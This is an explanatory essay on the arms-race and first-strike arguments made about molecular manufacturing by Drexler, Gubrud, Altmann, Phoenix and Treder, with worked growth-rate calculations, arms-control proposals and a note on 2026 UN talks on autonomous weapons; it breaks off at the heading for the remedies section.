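# Molecular manufacturing arms races and the argument about racing to advanced AI

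## What molecular manufacturing is, and the first warnings about war (1981 to 1995)

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products with tiny computer-controlled machines that put molecules in place. The machines would be a few to a few hundred nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms), and they could also build more machines like themselves. Nobody has built such a system. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in the 1980s, and by 1986 he was writing about how it would affect war. Rivals would know that a country whose factories can copy themselves could arm very fast.

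Four later writers turned this worry into an argument about arms races. Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, set it out in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on arms control, studied the military uses of nanotechnology and asked which of them governments should limit before anyone deploys them. Chris Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American group that campaigned for early planning. Mike Treder, who ran the group with Phoenix, argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that the technology threatened both nuclear deterrence and trade, which he credited with preventing a third world war. Similar claims about short leads and striking first are now part of the debate over advanced AI.

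### Drexler's proposal

Drexler's first paper on the subject, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Drexler argued that once chemists can design protein molecules, they can use them to build molecular machinery that can hold reactive chemical groups in position with atomic precision. This approach built upwards from molecules, while chip makers were trying to reach small scales by carving ever finer patterns into silicon.

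Drexler's popular version, *Engines of Creation* (1986, reissued in 2006 as *Engines of Creation 2.0*), begins by contrasting two styles of technology. From flint axes to silicon chips, people have shaped matter by chipping, heating and spraying it, always handling atoms in huge numbers at once. Drexler called this bulk technology. Molecular technology would handle atoms individually, and he used living cells as evidence that this is possible. A ribosome, the part of the cell that makes proteins, is in effect a programmable machine tool of molecular size. It reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, but cells can still work accurately. Drexler cited DNA-copying machinery that makes fewer than one error in a hundred billion operations because it proofreads.

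A ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, so Drexler needed several more steps. Engineers would first design proteins that serve as motors, bearings and arms. Those protein machines would build a second generation from tougher materials, such as ceramic or diamond. A second-generation machine, which Drexler called an assembler, would grip a workpiece, bring a reactive molecule up against one chosen spot, let the bond form, and repeat. He thought it could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including more assemblers, and he expected the technology to sweep the world within "ten to fifty years" (1996 to 2036). Chemists have argued ever since about whether any of this can work outside biology, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus when it reviewed the question for *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015).

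Most of what is now called nanotechnology is not molecular manufacturing. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, applies the term to work on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes carbon nanotubes and much else. *Nanotechnology as Global Catastrophic Risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008), a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, distinguishes the two by the size of the machines and what they make. In ordinary nanotechnology, large machines make small, simple components, and somebody then has to mix the particles into a sunscreen or package the chip by conventional means. In molecular manufacturing, nanoscale machines make complete products, including more nanoscale machines. Phoenix and Treder were concerned about these machines that build machines. They thought that nanotubes and sunscreen particles might turn out to be toxic,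 like other industrial materials, but would not cause a global catastrophe.

### From the assembler to the nanofactory

The assembler of 1986 was a tiny, self-contained, self-copying device, an idea Drexler soon abandoned. In a letter added to the 2006 edition, Drexler explained that further study had shown such devices to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) had described desktop-sized manufacturing systems instead. Later writers call such a system a nanofactory. It is a closed box in which great numbers of nanoscale machines, all fixed in position, turn a simple chemical feedstock into finished goods. The change also addresses the familiar fear of "grey goo", a runaway machine that copies itself until it has consumed the living world. The arms race argument does not involve grey goo and requires only a factory that makes another factory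 on its owner's command.

Molecular manufacturing would need a factory because a single machine would be far too slow. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that one fabricator (his word for the basic working unit) placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Useful output therefore requires an enormous number of fabricators working side by side, and a way to join what they make. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes a cube about 200 nanometres wide. Simple robotic machinery joins eight of these cubes into one twice as wide, then joins eight of those, and after about eighteen rounds the blocks are five centimetres wide. A factory about a metre across would make eight of these five-centimetre blocks in each cycle, and a cycle would last some hours. Products could unfold after leaving the factory, so they could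 be larger than the factory itself.

Phoenix worked out power, cooling, control and the effects of radiation damage, and concluded that the factory should be able to build its own duplicate. But he assumed a working fabricator, and wrote that no complete design for one existed, nor even a complete set of parameters. The fairly detailed engineering of the rest of the factory therefore depends on a component that nobody knows how to make.

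### The performance figures

The numbers in the arms race argument come from this design work. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler's *Nanosystems* gives a time of under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours) for assembling a one-kilogram object, and the same time in which a production system could double its own capital stock. Drexler's 2006 letter describes a ten-kilogram factory that makes ten kilograms of products "in hours or less".

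Phoenix and Treder relied mainly on a longer study that Phoenix finished in 2005. They reported that a kilogram-scale, desktop nanofactory could copy itself in a few hours, and that making a product would take roughly 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. They called this comparable to refining aluminium, but aluminium smelters use only about 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. They also wrote that if nanofactories built their own feedstock plants and solar collectors, the whole productive base might double in as little as a few days, though they said that without detailed designs this was "only speculation".

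The energy requirement explains the gap between hours and days. A one-kilogram factory that copies itself in four hours draws about 50 kilowatts. Supplying that much power would take about 250 square metres of ordinary solar panels in full sun, and the factory has to make those panels too before the next round can run at the same speed.

All of these are estimates for machines that do not exist, and experimental work is still a long way from building them. *A Molecular Assembler That Produces Polymers* (2020) described molecular machines that carry out chemical reactions as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage. The figures are best read as premises in an argument about what would happen to an arms race if something like them held.

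### Why self-copying would change arms production

In any ordinary build-up, a government runs short of workers and factories. It has to train more workers and build or convert factories, which need machine tools from other factories. The United States, with the largest industrial economy in the world, needed years to do this in the Second World War. Chip plants face the same limit in peacetime. Because a chip plant cannot make another chip plant, each generation of production line has cost more than the last, according to a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. A plant that could make a copy of itself would avoid this limit, since the next plant would cost about as much as any other product of the same weight. It would also need no workforce, because a computer would control every step. Phoenix and Treder concluded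 that labour and capital would add very little to the price of anything made in a nanofactory. The owner would need blueprints, feedstock and energy. Copying a blueprint costs next to nothing, and they guessed that feedstock would add a few dollars per kilogram.

Capacity that starts at M and doubles every T days reaches M × 2^(t/T) after t days. If one kilogram of nanofactory doubles every three days, which is a fair reading of "a few", it grows to a tonne after a month and about a thousand tonnes after two. Building those thousand tonnes would take around 210 gigawatt-hours, or nine days' output from a large power station. Reaching a million tonnes after a third month would take more than twenty-four years of the same station's output. Energy and raw materials therefore become the limits on growth, and a state that wants to keep doubling needs land for its solar collectors.

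Self-copying also does not supply designs. Phoenix and Treder expected software to take the largest share of the work on any weapon that has to respond to its surroundings, and thought that the speed of programming might limit how quickly new kinds of weapon appeared. People would still be needed to invent a drone, even if making thousands of copies required no human labour. The time needed for design would give a state's neighbours little protection against simple weapons or ones it had designed in advance.

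### Stability and deterrence

Writers on nanotechnology and war borrowed their terms from the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the argument is hard to follow without three of those terms.

Arms race stability is the condition in which neither side gains much by building up faster than the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a good example of an attempt to secure it. Had one superpower put up a nationwide defence against missiles, the other would have built more missiles to get through it, which would in turn have called for more defences. By agreeing to keep such defences very small, both governments removed one of the main reasons to go on adding warheads. (They went on adding them for years anyway, so the treaty was at best a partial success.)

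Crisis stability concerns a shorter period, the days or minutes of a confrontation. It holds when neither side gains much by moving or striking first. Missiles with many warheads in fixed silos weakened it in the 1970s and 1980s. Suppose each missile carries ten warheads and an attacker aims two at each enemy silo. One missile can then destroy five enemy missiles and their fifty warheads, if it is launched before they are. Both sides know this, so a general who expects an attack has a reason to fire before losing the means to. Pre-emption means attacking, or building up arms, because one expects a rival to do so first.

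Mutual assured destruction is deterrence in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. In the 1960s the American defence secretary Robert McNamara said that American forces should be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Missile submarines made such a threat believable because an attacker could not find them all at once. The Soviet Union had missile submarines too.

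Slow production also helped stabilize the nuclear balance without anyone having to plan it. Building a new missile force took years, so a rival could see it happening and respond. If molecular manufacturing could double an arsenal every few days, a delay that would hardly have mattered in the Cold War could leave one side with many times the arsenal of the other.

### The first warnings

In the opening chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicts that military competition will drive the technology forward, giving the example of aerospace companies eager for diamond fibre. He expects the race to go on "whether we wish it or not" unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls stop it. He could already point to Japan, which had reportedly begun a multimillion-dollar programme on self-assembling molecular motors and computers.

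Drexler discussed the matter at length in two later chapters, "Engines of Destruction" and "Strategies and Survival". He argued that states could use assemblers to make advanced weapons quickly and in vast numbers, and that the first state to reach the breakthrough might rapidly gain a decisive military force. He thought this danger was different in kind from that of nuclear weapons, because a bomb can only destroy, while swarms of small, programmable machines could also take over a territory and police it. He considered holding the technology back but decided against it, because small laboratories are hard to inspect and a ban that only the democracies honoured would give somebody else the lead. He wanted the democracies to stay ahead, to cooperate with one another and where possible with their rivals, and to use their lead to build defensive systems, which he called active shields.

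This advice has a problem that occupied almost everyone who later wrote on the subject. If the first state to develop the technology gains a decisive force, its rivals have good reason to fear its lead, however democratic it is and whatever it says about shields. In 1986 Drexler was writing mostly for readers in the country he hoped would win, and his advice had less to offer a reader in Moscow.

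Five years later he returned to the problem in *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. One scenario in its chapter *Policy and Prospects* (1991) has Japan in the lead, Europe second and hostile, and the United States catching up, helped by its software expertise. Every side has public and secret programmes to pursue the military possibilities. Strategists play out nanotechnology wars on paper and on computers, and "come away shaken", because the longer they look, the more ways they find for a technologically superior power to exploit its position. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how governments would behave, but it shifts the danger from the weapons themselves to what each bloc believes about the others' progress, which is the subject of most of the later argument.

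The first warning from a senior military figure came in 1995, when Admiral David Jeremiah spoke at a conference on molecular nanotechnology held by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found. Jeremiah had until recently been vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the American armed forces. *Nano-tech: Is Small Scary?*, an article posted by Stanford University, quotes him as saying that the military applications of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power. Later writers on the subject often cited this remark, understandably, since it showed that the idea had reached someone with real experience of strategy. It was not evidence that the technology would work, because Jeremiah had no special knowledge of that question.

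In the same speech, Jeremiah also warned that an "uninformed policy maker" would restrict the technology, stifle its commercial development at home, and so give those who ignored the restrictions an "irrevocable advantage". Drexler rejected a ban for a similar reason. The argument is strong only if the advantage would be irrevocable, because a lead that others can close within a year or two is a much weaker reason to refuse limits. It also leaves out limits that bind everyone and that inspectors can check, the option arms controllers would naturally ask about. Neither man had shown how large a lead would have to be, or how long it would have to last, before a rival could no longer catch up.

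## Gubrud and Altmann on why a race between equals would be unstable (1997 to 2006)

Drexler had told the democracies to stay ahead. Gubrud asked what would happen if nobody could, and concluded that two states with equally good molecular manufacturing would be a greater danger to each other than two nuclear powers are. Each would want to start building up its arms before the other did, and once both had done so, each would gain by attacking first.

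Gubrud wrote when the American armed forces were confident. The United States and its allies had beaten Iraq in 1991 with few losses, and Pentagon planners were promising that better technology would let them dominate any enemy. Gubrud replied that Iraq had fewer forces and older weapons, so the victory was no evidence of how the same arsenal would fare against an equal.

### How the race would begin

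Gubrud thought that nobody was racing in 1997 because nobody was close to building an assembler. He expected a race to begin once success looked about five years away. Governments would then see that military strength would depend mainly on a country's place in the technology race, since most countries already have the raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. None would want to keep an army that a neighbour could soon make useless. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead, and Russia, China, India and Israel to join in. He did not defend the figure of five years, but the argument would work as well with three or ten.

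He expected several states to develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time, because getting it early is expensive and the cost rises steeply with each year gained. A government would pay that much only if it felt a threat like the one that prompted the American atomic bomb project. Without such a threat, sceptics would hold the budget down, the research would have to fund itself through saleable products, and the industry would develop in several countries at once. Countries that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind.

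A state that did break away would have at most a few years to decide whether to use its lead to stop any rival from catching up. Gubrud doubted that it would attack, because its rivals would still have nuclear weapons and a democratic government would find it hard to make war on a large country that had not provoked it. Phoenix and Treder later disagreed with his conclusion. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 fits his view, since the United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. In his account, fear of such a lead drives the race, even though no state is likely to gain one.

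The technology would also let local production replace much of world trade, removing a common interest in peace. It would give states more to quarrel over, because the oceans, Antarctica and space would become worth owning.

### What a head start is worth

If two states had the same technology, the lead that mattered would be a head start in production, and it could be very short. Gubrud supposed that self-copying machines might double in number in as little as fifteen minutes. They would multiply for some hours until they ran short of energy or materials, and then build a second set of machines, which would make the weapons. The build-up could take as little as a day. A state that started one doubling late would have roughly half its rival's forces, and he thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed.

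Suppose that both sides start with M kilograms of factory and double it every T hours, that weapons grow in proportion to factories, and that the laggard starts L hours late. At time t the leader has M × 2^(t/T) and the laggard has M × 2^((t − L)/T), so the force ratio is 2^(L/T). This ratio depends only on L and T, so it stays constant for as long as both sides keep growing, even though the gap in tonnes widens.

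The outcome therefore depends on the doubling time. Gubrud's fifteen minutes gives very different results from the three days based on Phoenix and Treder's guess.

| | Doubling every 15 minutes | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| Force ratio after a one-hour lead | 16 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| Lead that gives about 1,000 to 1 | 2.5 hours | 30 days |
| Growth from 1 kg to a billion tonnes (about 40 doublings) | 10 hours | 120 days |
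| Time from the leader's start until a rival 1,000 to 1 behind draws level at that limit | 12.5 hours | 150 days |

At the slower rate, an hour's delay would put a side about 1 per cent behind, which is far smaller than the error in any intelligence estimate. Small differences in quality would matter more. If one side's factories double every 3 days and the other's every 3.3, and they start together, the faster side will have about twelve times its rival's mass when it reaches a billion tonnes.

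Doubling every fifteen minutes could not last long, because it would soon need more energy than was available. At Phoenix and Treder's figure of 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the whole American electricity supply, about half a terawatt on average, could power roughly 600 tonnes of growth every fifteen minutes. One kilogram would reach that limit after nineteen doublings, in just under five hours, and the stock would then grow by a steady 2,500 tonnes an hour. If two states had supplies of that size, a one-hour lead would at first give the leader 16 times as much as its rival, but only about 5 per cent more by the end of the first day. Doubling could then continue only at the slower pace of factories that build their own solar collectors. Gubrud expected later machines to use much less energy, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

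A lead gained by starting early also runs out. If each side's build-up doubles every three days up to a limit of a billion tonnes, and one side starts 30 days earlier, the leader is about 1,000 to 1 ahead from day 30 to day 120. It then reaches its limit, and the laggard halves the ratio every three days until the two are equal on day 150. By then the leader has gained nothing from its early start unless it has already used its advantage. If one side has a higher limit because it has more territory and sunlight, the final ratio depends only on the two limits, whoever started first. Gubrud warned that a weaker state might begin its build-up in secret and then, once its enemies caught on, feel that it had to strike before its lead disappeared.

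### Forces in close contact

Gubrud argued that even if both sides reached their limits without fighting, the peace would be fragile, especially where no border separated their forces. At sea, huge numbers of cheap sensors would expose even missile submarines. Each side would fill the water with small machines to watch and threaten the other's, until opposing weapons were in contact throughout the sea.

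An attacker could then set all its machines to strike at the same instant. The victim may have programmed its own machines to hit back, but the alarm can reach them no faster than light, and they need time to process it. Surprise helps the attacker more when a strike takes less time, and strikes take less time as the forces grow because the machines are closer together. A billion machines spread evenly through the oceans' roughly 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water would be about a kilometre apart, and a trillion would be about a hundred metres apart. The danger may be greater at sea than Gubrud allowed, because water blocks most radio signals and a warning sent by sound would take almost an hour to travel 5,000 kilometres.

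He thought the case was even stronger for satellites in near-Earth orbit, where beam weapons could strike almost instantly. Along land borders, missiles would leave very little time, but that time would not keep shrinking towards zero as the forces grew. His argument is most convincing for these contested zones, but he did not show that winning the first second of a war at sea would also disarm the enemy at home.

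### Nuclear weapons as a restraint

Gubrud gave reasons to doubt that a nuclear arsenal based at home would always deter others from starting a war. Self-copying machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and produce interceptors in almost any number. Insect-sized devices could slip into missile bases and disable the weapons at a chosen moment. States have traditionally tolerated spying, so a government that found such devices might not know whether a war had begun.

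He admitted that all of this assumes one side does nothing in response. A nuclear state that saw the danger could build more warheads and hide them better. With molecular manufacturing it could make millions of them, and their radiation would be especially damaging to nanoscale machinery. The outcome might be a new balance of terror, much larger than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

Gubrud concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete", but the body of his paper makes a more cautious and better supported claim. There he wrote that nuclear weapons in large numbers "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", though he feared that commanders might not stay calm, or might persuade themselves that a war could be confined to the contested zones.

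His historical evidence about the pace of change comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, thirteen years after the first Soviet bomb, when long-range missiles were cutting warning times to minutes. Stockpiles kept growing for decades, but both sides came to accept that neither could win. He inferred that the most dangerous time is when a new kind of weapon arrives. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one rivalry.

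### Gubrud's remedies

Gubrud wanted states to promise not to mass-produce weapons with molecular manufacturing or prepare plants to do so, and to let treaty partners monitor their territory. He thought this would be much easier to arrange in peacetime than during a build-up. He considered the most urgent new step to be a worldwide treaty banning the placement or testing of destructive devices in orbit and the aiming of ground-based weapons at objects in space. He also wanted governments to settle who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone could exploit them. He called for complete nuclear disarmament too, although his own argument gives nuclear weapons a stabilizing role. In the long run he saw no alternative to an integrated security system, in effect a single global regime, in which nations would agree on common laws and keep their own local ones.

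Monitoring would have to be fast as well as thorough. With three-day doubling, a rival that cheats for a month before anyone notices is 1,000 to 1 ahead. A country with a million tonnes of civilian nanofactories has also done most of its growing already, since it needs only ten more doublings to reach a billion. If those civilian plants can make weapons too, a promise not to prepare military plants offers little protection.

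### Altmann's assessment

Altmann's *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) covered the same issues from an arms control perspective. He had worked on disarmament since 1985, partly on sensors for checking that states keep their agreements, and had published an article on military nanotechnology with Gubrud in 2004. Most of the book deals with ordinary nanotechnology, such as smaller computers and stronger materials. Altmann put molecular manufacturing in separate sections because any discussion of it had to be more speculative.

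Altmann called the feasibility of molecular manufacturing disputed and wrote that nobody had a credible date for it. The chemist Richard Smalley had declared self-copying mechanical nanorobots impossible in 2001. Drexler and colleagues had replied, and a later exchange between Smalley and Drexler had clarified little. Altmann knew of no refereed paper that criticised the basic concept. He therefore took a precautionary approach and treated anything that did not obviously contradict the laws of nature as possible.

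Altmann disagreed with Gubrud about the speed of a build-up. He found growth within hours or days implausible in the introductory phase, because engineers, like programmers, would still be finding mistakes that show up only in practice. He thought it conceivable once the machines were in wide use, and added that even an early military programme might multiply some weapons quickly. Materials would also limit growth, since factories would still need deliveries of steel, titanium or copper for conventional equipment. Growth from local materials would therefore favour small weapons made of light elements such as carbon and nitrogen. But small weapons are slow and short-ranged, and destroying a ship or a bunker takes tens or hundreds of kilograms of explosive, so a good part of any useful arsenal would grow more slowly than the smallest machines could.

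Altmann accepted most of the rest of Gubrud's argument but had doubts about mass shelters and interceptors. His agreement is not independent support, because his pages on molecular manufacturing draw heavily on Gubrud's paper and Gubrud commented on parts of his text. Altmann added that allies might race too, since even between close partners, each would worry about what the other could do with a lead.

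He also looked at defences, including filters with pores the size of molecules, sealed equipment and patrols of guardian robots. He saw "no indications of defence dominance", and so expected pre-emptive attack to remain attractive. An enemy could disguise its machines as guardians or reprogram the real ones, and Drexler's active shields have the same problem. A state that could defend itself cheaply would have much less to fear from a rival's head start. But Altmann was judging machines that nobody has designed, and his failure to find signs that defence would win is only weak evidence that it would lose.

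### Limits before deployment

Altmann's remedy was preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits to a weapon or military technology before anyone deploys it. Researchers first study what the technology can do, then how armed forces would use it. They judge the results against criteria and work out possible limits and ways to check compliance. Under the criteria, which Altmann took from a joint German research project, a technology raises concern if it would undermine arms control treaties or the laws of war, upset the military balance, feed an arms race, spread easily, or harm people, society or the environment. Altmann admitted that the arms race criterion does little to distinguish between military applications, because nearly all of them would feed an arms race.

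In a shorter report, Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, recommended limits in seven areas:

- a ban on distributed sensors smaller than several centimetres
- no development of metal-free small arms and ammunition, which metal detectors would miss, and an updated Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe
- a ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes to the body that have no medical purpose
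- a ban on armed autonomous systems or, failing that, a human decision before any weapon fires
- a ban, with very few exceptions, on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres
- a general ban on space weapons
- stronger conventions on chemical and biological weapons

None of these deals with molecular manufacturing itself. Altmann thought nobody could design limits for it until its feasibility was clearer, and he asked for studies of feasibility first. The ban on small mobile machines would still cover the swarms Gubrud imagined in the sea, however they were made.

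### The verification problem

Altmann preferred limits that inspectors could check from the outside, for example by measuring a machine or seeing whether it carries a gun. Checking gets harder as the objects get smaller, more numerous and more useful to civilians. Instruments can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from the other side of the world, but inspectors have to enter factories to check for chemical weapons. With self-copying machines, they might have to find the first one, since a single machine is enough to start making more.

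The Foresight Institute had dismissed a treaty in 2000, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Jeremiah had made much the same point five years earlier. Altmann answered that no treaty has ever had perfect verification, and that the risk of undetected cheating should be compared with the risk of having no limits. This is a good answer for most weapons, where minor cheating brings only a small advantage, but it is weaker for machines that copy themselves, because a small hidden stock becomes a large one unless inspectors find it within a few doubling times.

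Altmann concluded that effective inspections would have to be about as intrusive as those a state carries out on its own citizens and companies. Armed forces could hardly function under such inspections because they depend on secrecy. He hoped that this conflict would push governments towards stronger international law and, eventually, an international monopoly of legitimate force. This is close to Gubrud's global regime, though Altmann reached it through the problem of inspection. In the nearer term he looked to the United States, which he estimated spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He argued that this margin would let it slow down for a considerable time without facing a technological threat from anyone else.

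### From Altmann's proposal to the United Nations

Diplomats have kept discussing Altmann's proposal on armed autonomous systems long after he made it. He wanted to ban all reusable armed vehicles without a crew, which would have required the United States to stop mounting missiles on its Predator drones. He included remotely controlled vehicles because their owners could secretly convert them to autonomous operation. As a fallback, he proposed that a person must choose the target and release the weapon. Inspectors could not confirm compliance beforehand, since new software could remove the human control, but most laws of war are also rules for judging conduct afterwards. He conceded that armies would find the rule hard to keep once many crewless machines were monitoring and threatening one another, which is the situation Gubrud had feared at sea.

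Armed drones have since spread to many armies, and diplomats have spent years working on something closer to the fallback. On 21 November 2026, after a week of United Nations talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a text.

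Altmann had urged governments to negotiate while a weapon still seemed remote and of little military use, because it would then be easier to give up. ABC News reported that by November 2026 activists were saying that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

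## The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on striking first, and what became of its forecast (2002 to 2026)

Gubrud doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to disarm its rivals, but Phoenix and Treder thought that one might, and that a lead of a few months could be enough. If governments came to believe this, the first to own a nanofactory might attack the others just to keep them from attacking first.

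The two men founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002 and ran it as unpaid volunteers. When the futurist Jamais Cascio (2006) interviewed them for *Revolution in a Box*, they called for "responsible rapid development". They expected somebody to build nanofactories anyway, so they thought the only realistic alternative was irresponsible development. For them, responsible development meant preventing both an arms race and a monopoly by any one country, bloc or company.

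Phoenix and Treder's early plan, set out in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), was to give almost everyone a locked nanofactory. The home model would be about the size of a microwave oven. It would need a central controller's permission before making anything, and would accept only designs that carried the controller's cryptographic signature. If somebody cut the connection, the factory could permanently disable itself. Inventors could still combine ready-made blocks about a thousand atoms wide, but no block would contain the machinery needed to build another nanofactory. Phoenix and Treder wanted these factories released early because they feared that unmet demand would otherwise create a black market and encourage a second development project, which would be easier than the first and more dangerous.

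They thought the lock could be "virtually unbreakable", but even a perfect lock would restrain only customers. Whoever ran the controller could still make weapons, and so could a government that had developed its own nanofactory. The plan addressed crime and terrorism more than war between states, and it gave the central authority something close to the monopoly that the Center wanted to prevent.

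### Why deterrence might fail

Phoenix and Treder wrote most fully about the danger of war in their 2008 chapter for the volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. They gave three reasons why mutual assured destruction might not work between states armed by nanofactories.

One was the number of players. The Cold War had two main players, and their stand-off became fairly stable once they reached rough parity. Many more states could afford nanofactories. Every pair of rivals has to stay at peace, and the number of pairs rises from one with two rivals to 45 with ten and 190 with twenty. A force large enough to deter one enemy may also be too small to deter two that act together.

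More pairs create more chances of failure, but they do not show that any pair will start racing. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, pointed out that only ten of roughly 200 nations have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. Nuclear weapons are expensive, so this proves little about cheap ones. Chemical and biological weapons, their other example, are better evidence because they cost much less and have not led to a comparable race either.

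Phoenix and Treder's next reason was that the capability would be cheap and easy to hide. Nuclear programmes are hard to conceal, but a starter nanofactory might be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, and could then build bigger ones. Treder had argued in 2005 that a government with a finished design could produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, so its neighbours would hardly know how strong it was. But secrecy can also support deterrence, because a state with hidden factories is hard to disarm.

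Their last reason was how quickly the balance of power could shift. Governments would distrust one another and misjudge one another's strength. Phoenix and Treder admitted that this uncertainty might make leaders cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to attack before a rival had finished arming. They did not say which effect would be stronger. They also feared accidental war, because autonomous weapons in close contact with an enemy's might escalate a clash before any human could stop it.

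### Trade, robots and the cost of war

Like Gubrud, Treder expected local production to replace much of world trade and so remove a reason for countries to stay on good terms. Trade in designs would continue, but Phoenix and Treder did not expect it to keep the peace, because designs are easy to copy and countries might accuse each other of theft. The loss of trade could also cause trouble inside countries. Treder noted that China relied on more than $40 billion of foreign investment a year, and feared violent unrest there if foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods.

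Trade is a weaker safeguard against war than this suggests. Germany sold more to Britain than to any other country in 1913 and was at war with it a year later. Self-sufficiency would also remove some causes of war, since a country that runs on sunlight and carbon has no need to fight over oil. Treder raised this possibility but thought the loss of shared interests would matter more, though he gave no evidence for this.

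The 2008 chapter added that molecular manufacturing would weaken some of the reasons to avoid war. A conqueror today usually gains less from owning a ruined neighbour than from trading with an intact one, but this would matter less if nanofactories could rebuild the ruins quickly. Robots could occupy territory without risking the attacker's soldiers, and less lethal weapons might make aggression seem more acceptable. Phoenix and Treder did not expect any of this to spare civilians, and thought machines might make it easier to fight in cities.

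Both points are reasonable for wars over territory. They apply much less when the defender can destroy the attacker's cities with nuclear weapons, because factories could cheaply rebuild the buildings but could not replace the people.

### The first-mover argument

The argument for striking first starts from how fast nanofactories could multiply. If the owner of the first one also has weapon designs ready, Phoenix and Treder wrote, "even a few months' advantage could be decisive". The owner would then have every incentive to take the technology away from everyone else before they caught up. Phoenix and Treder had told Cascio that even a medium-sized country would probably become the world's dominant power if it alone had the technology and was ruthless enough.

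Other governments can work this out, so each expects whichever state builds a nanofactory first to attack at once. A state that finishes its first nanofactory without being attacked therefore concludes that nobody else has one. It also knows that its lead will not last, so it attacks while it still feels sure of being ahead. A leader that held back would not be safe either, because the next state to succeed would see that nobody had attacked it, wrongly conclude that it was first, and strike.

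The reasoning depends on how likely an earlier owner would have been to attack by now. Let p be the probability, judged beforehand, that a rival got there first, and let s be the probability that such a rival would already have struck. If no attack has come, the probability that a rival is ahead is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). With p at 0.5, this is zero only if s is 1. It is 9 per cent if s is 0.9, and 33 per cent if s is 0.5. An attacker who wrongly believed it was first would be starting a war with an enemy that has had longer to prepare.

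There are good reasons to think s would be well below 1. The earlier owner may not want a war, and the United States did not start one during its nuclear monopoly. It may not know that the newcomer exists, since Phoenix and Treder expected nanofactories to be easy to hide. Or the earlier owner may still be building up, which could take months if its factories double only every few days.

Secrecy also makes a first strike less likely to work. The attacker has to find every programme, and if it misses one small factory, the victim can begin again, now with a strong motive for revenge. In 2014 Phoenix told the American charity evaluator GiveWell that a secret government programme might succeed in as little as ten years and give no warning. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he thought such a programme could hire capable but little-known scientists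 whose absence no one would notice. If he was right, a state that finished first would often not know whom to attack.

Phoenix and Treder also did not explain how the first mover would deal with existing nuclear weapons. A single surviving missile submarine could destroy dozens of cities, so the first mover would have to disable nearly all of these weapons within a few months, using machines nobody had tried in war. Gubrud had suggested some ways to do this, but he also thought large nuclear arsenals ought to deter an attack.

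Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that a failed first strike might bring on the war that the attacker had hoped to avoid. In their conclusion they added, in brackets, that the case for instability needed careful scrutiny, because people who wrongly believed it might make "unnecessary and destructive attempts at pre-emption". This warning deserved more prominence. Governments act on what they believe, so the first-mover argument could cause a war even if no state could really gain a decisive lead.

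### From avoiding war to world dictatorship

If an arms race is too unstable to live with, the obvious alternative is to disarm one's rivals and keep them disarmed. Phoenix and Treder thought this could lead to a world dictatorship. The most direct route was a successful first strike, but a state might also win a longer and more destructive war between equals. Or governments might build a world authority peacefully, through a stronger version of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the gradual growth of international institutions.

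The technology would give any such authority a reason to watch everyone. One unrestricted nanofactory could build every weapon in its design library for an owner with no technical skill, so most governments would want to keep such factories from their own citizens as well as foreigners. The same factories could make cheap sensors for the surveillance.

Phoenix and Treder regarded permanent subjugation as a catastrophe even without mass killing. They also worried that a milder regime, such as an arms control body, might restrict access to space so tightly that nobody could ever settle there. Badly designed controls might provoke a revolt, and by then few people outside the regime would have any experience of defending themselves against the technology. They thought a global war or domination by governments armed with nanotechnology would probably come before 2100. They offered no calculation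 for this forecast, which depends on the technology working and on every later step of the argument being right.

### The remedies

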